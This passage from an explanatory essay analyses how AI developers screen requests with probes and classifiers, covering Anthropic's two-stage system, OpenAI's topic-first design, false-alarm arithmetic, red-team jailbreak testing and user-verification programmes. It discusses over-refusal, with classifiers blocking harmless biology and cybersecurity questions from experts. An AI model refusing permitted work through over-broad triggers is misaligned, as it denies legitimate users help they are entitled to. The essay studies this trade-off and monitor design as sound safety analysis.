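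This probe screens all conversations and escalates the suspicious ones to a separate classifier. Anthropic ran the system alongside its existing safeguards on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system needed about one fortieth of the computation that a single classifier would need to read everything. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

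At a refusal rate of 0.05%, false alarms affect at most about one request in 2,000, far fewer than in the 1% example. They could still burden some users. If biology and chemistry made up 1% of traffic and all the refusals fell there, 5% of those requests would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues don't give a rate for scientists, but they found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separately trained classifiers did, even though they had set all of these detectors to refuse the same share of general conversations. The probe therefore seems to have depended more on topic than the classifiers did.

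Combining the probe and the classifier may reduce false alarms, because the two seem to use partly different information. On attempted jailbreaks, their scores agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did. If both reacted to the same technical words, a second check would remove few of the first one's false alarms.

### Topic first, harm second

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their system with safeguards that OpenAI described in 2025. OpenAI's design uses a fast classifier to check only whether content is related to biology. A second classifier, which needs more compute, then examines the biology-related content.

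This design uses one classifier to recognise topic, which is easier, and a second to recognise harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 of a million prompts are about biology and that 50 of these are harmful. The topic classifier passes 95% of the biology prompts and 1% of all other prompts to the second classifier. Of the biology prompts it receives, the second classifier flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags no prompts on other topics.

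The second classifier then reads only 19,400 prompts, less than 2% of the total. The system catches about 43 of the 50 harmful prompts and raises about 189 false alarms. Its overall false-alarm rate is only 0.02%, but all the false alarms fall on people asking about biology, for whom the rate is 1.9%. Topic screening therefore saves much of the computation and prevents false alarms for other users, but it barely reduces them for people asking about biology.

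Nearly every harmful prompt the second classifier receives will be about biology, as will the harmless prompts that most resemble them, so high accuracy on general traffic is weak evidence that it will perform well. Its task is much closer to telling apart Schwarz's matched pairs, on which probes did far worse than on ordinary test sets. A developer should therefore test it on harmless expert questions from the same field.

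Using two stages also means missing more harmful prompts, because a prompt has to be flagged by both. In the example, catch rates of 95% and 90% combine to 85.5%. A harmful request that the first stage doesn't recognise as biology never reaches the second, so improving the second stage wouldn't help catch it. Anthropic's first stage tests for harm, so it doesn't depend strictly on topic, but this is a harder task for a probe that uses little compute.

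### When the text isn't enough

Some of Anthropic's more recent safeguards respond to a detection without refusing the request. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that when the model's classifiers detect "cyber use", an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber capability. A false alarm is less of a problem for the user because a somewhat less capable model still answers, so a broad trigger is easier to justify.

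Users still notice when the safeguards activate. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists three topics that trigger them: biology, cybersecurity and the development of frontier AI models. He argues that Anthropic should reduce the activation rate to 1% and eventually 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests aren't malicious, although he accepts its decision to prioritise avoiding misses.

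Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same trade-off. Because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and expects its classifiers to keep blocking some benign or borderline uses. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but the card's summary gives no rate. The model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, so most of the unnecessary blocking in this area probably comes from the classifiers.

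Better classifiers can't remove all of these errors. If an authorised security tester and a criminal send the same words in the same context, the model computes the same activations for both, and any probe gives both the same score. The two differ in who they are and whether they have permission, which can't be verified from the prompt.

Both companies therefore consider who the user is as well as the text. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites security teams to apply for advanced capabilities through its Cyber Verification Program. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to offer the model's most advanced cyber capabilities first to a group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also applies stricter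 refusals to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.
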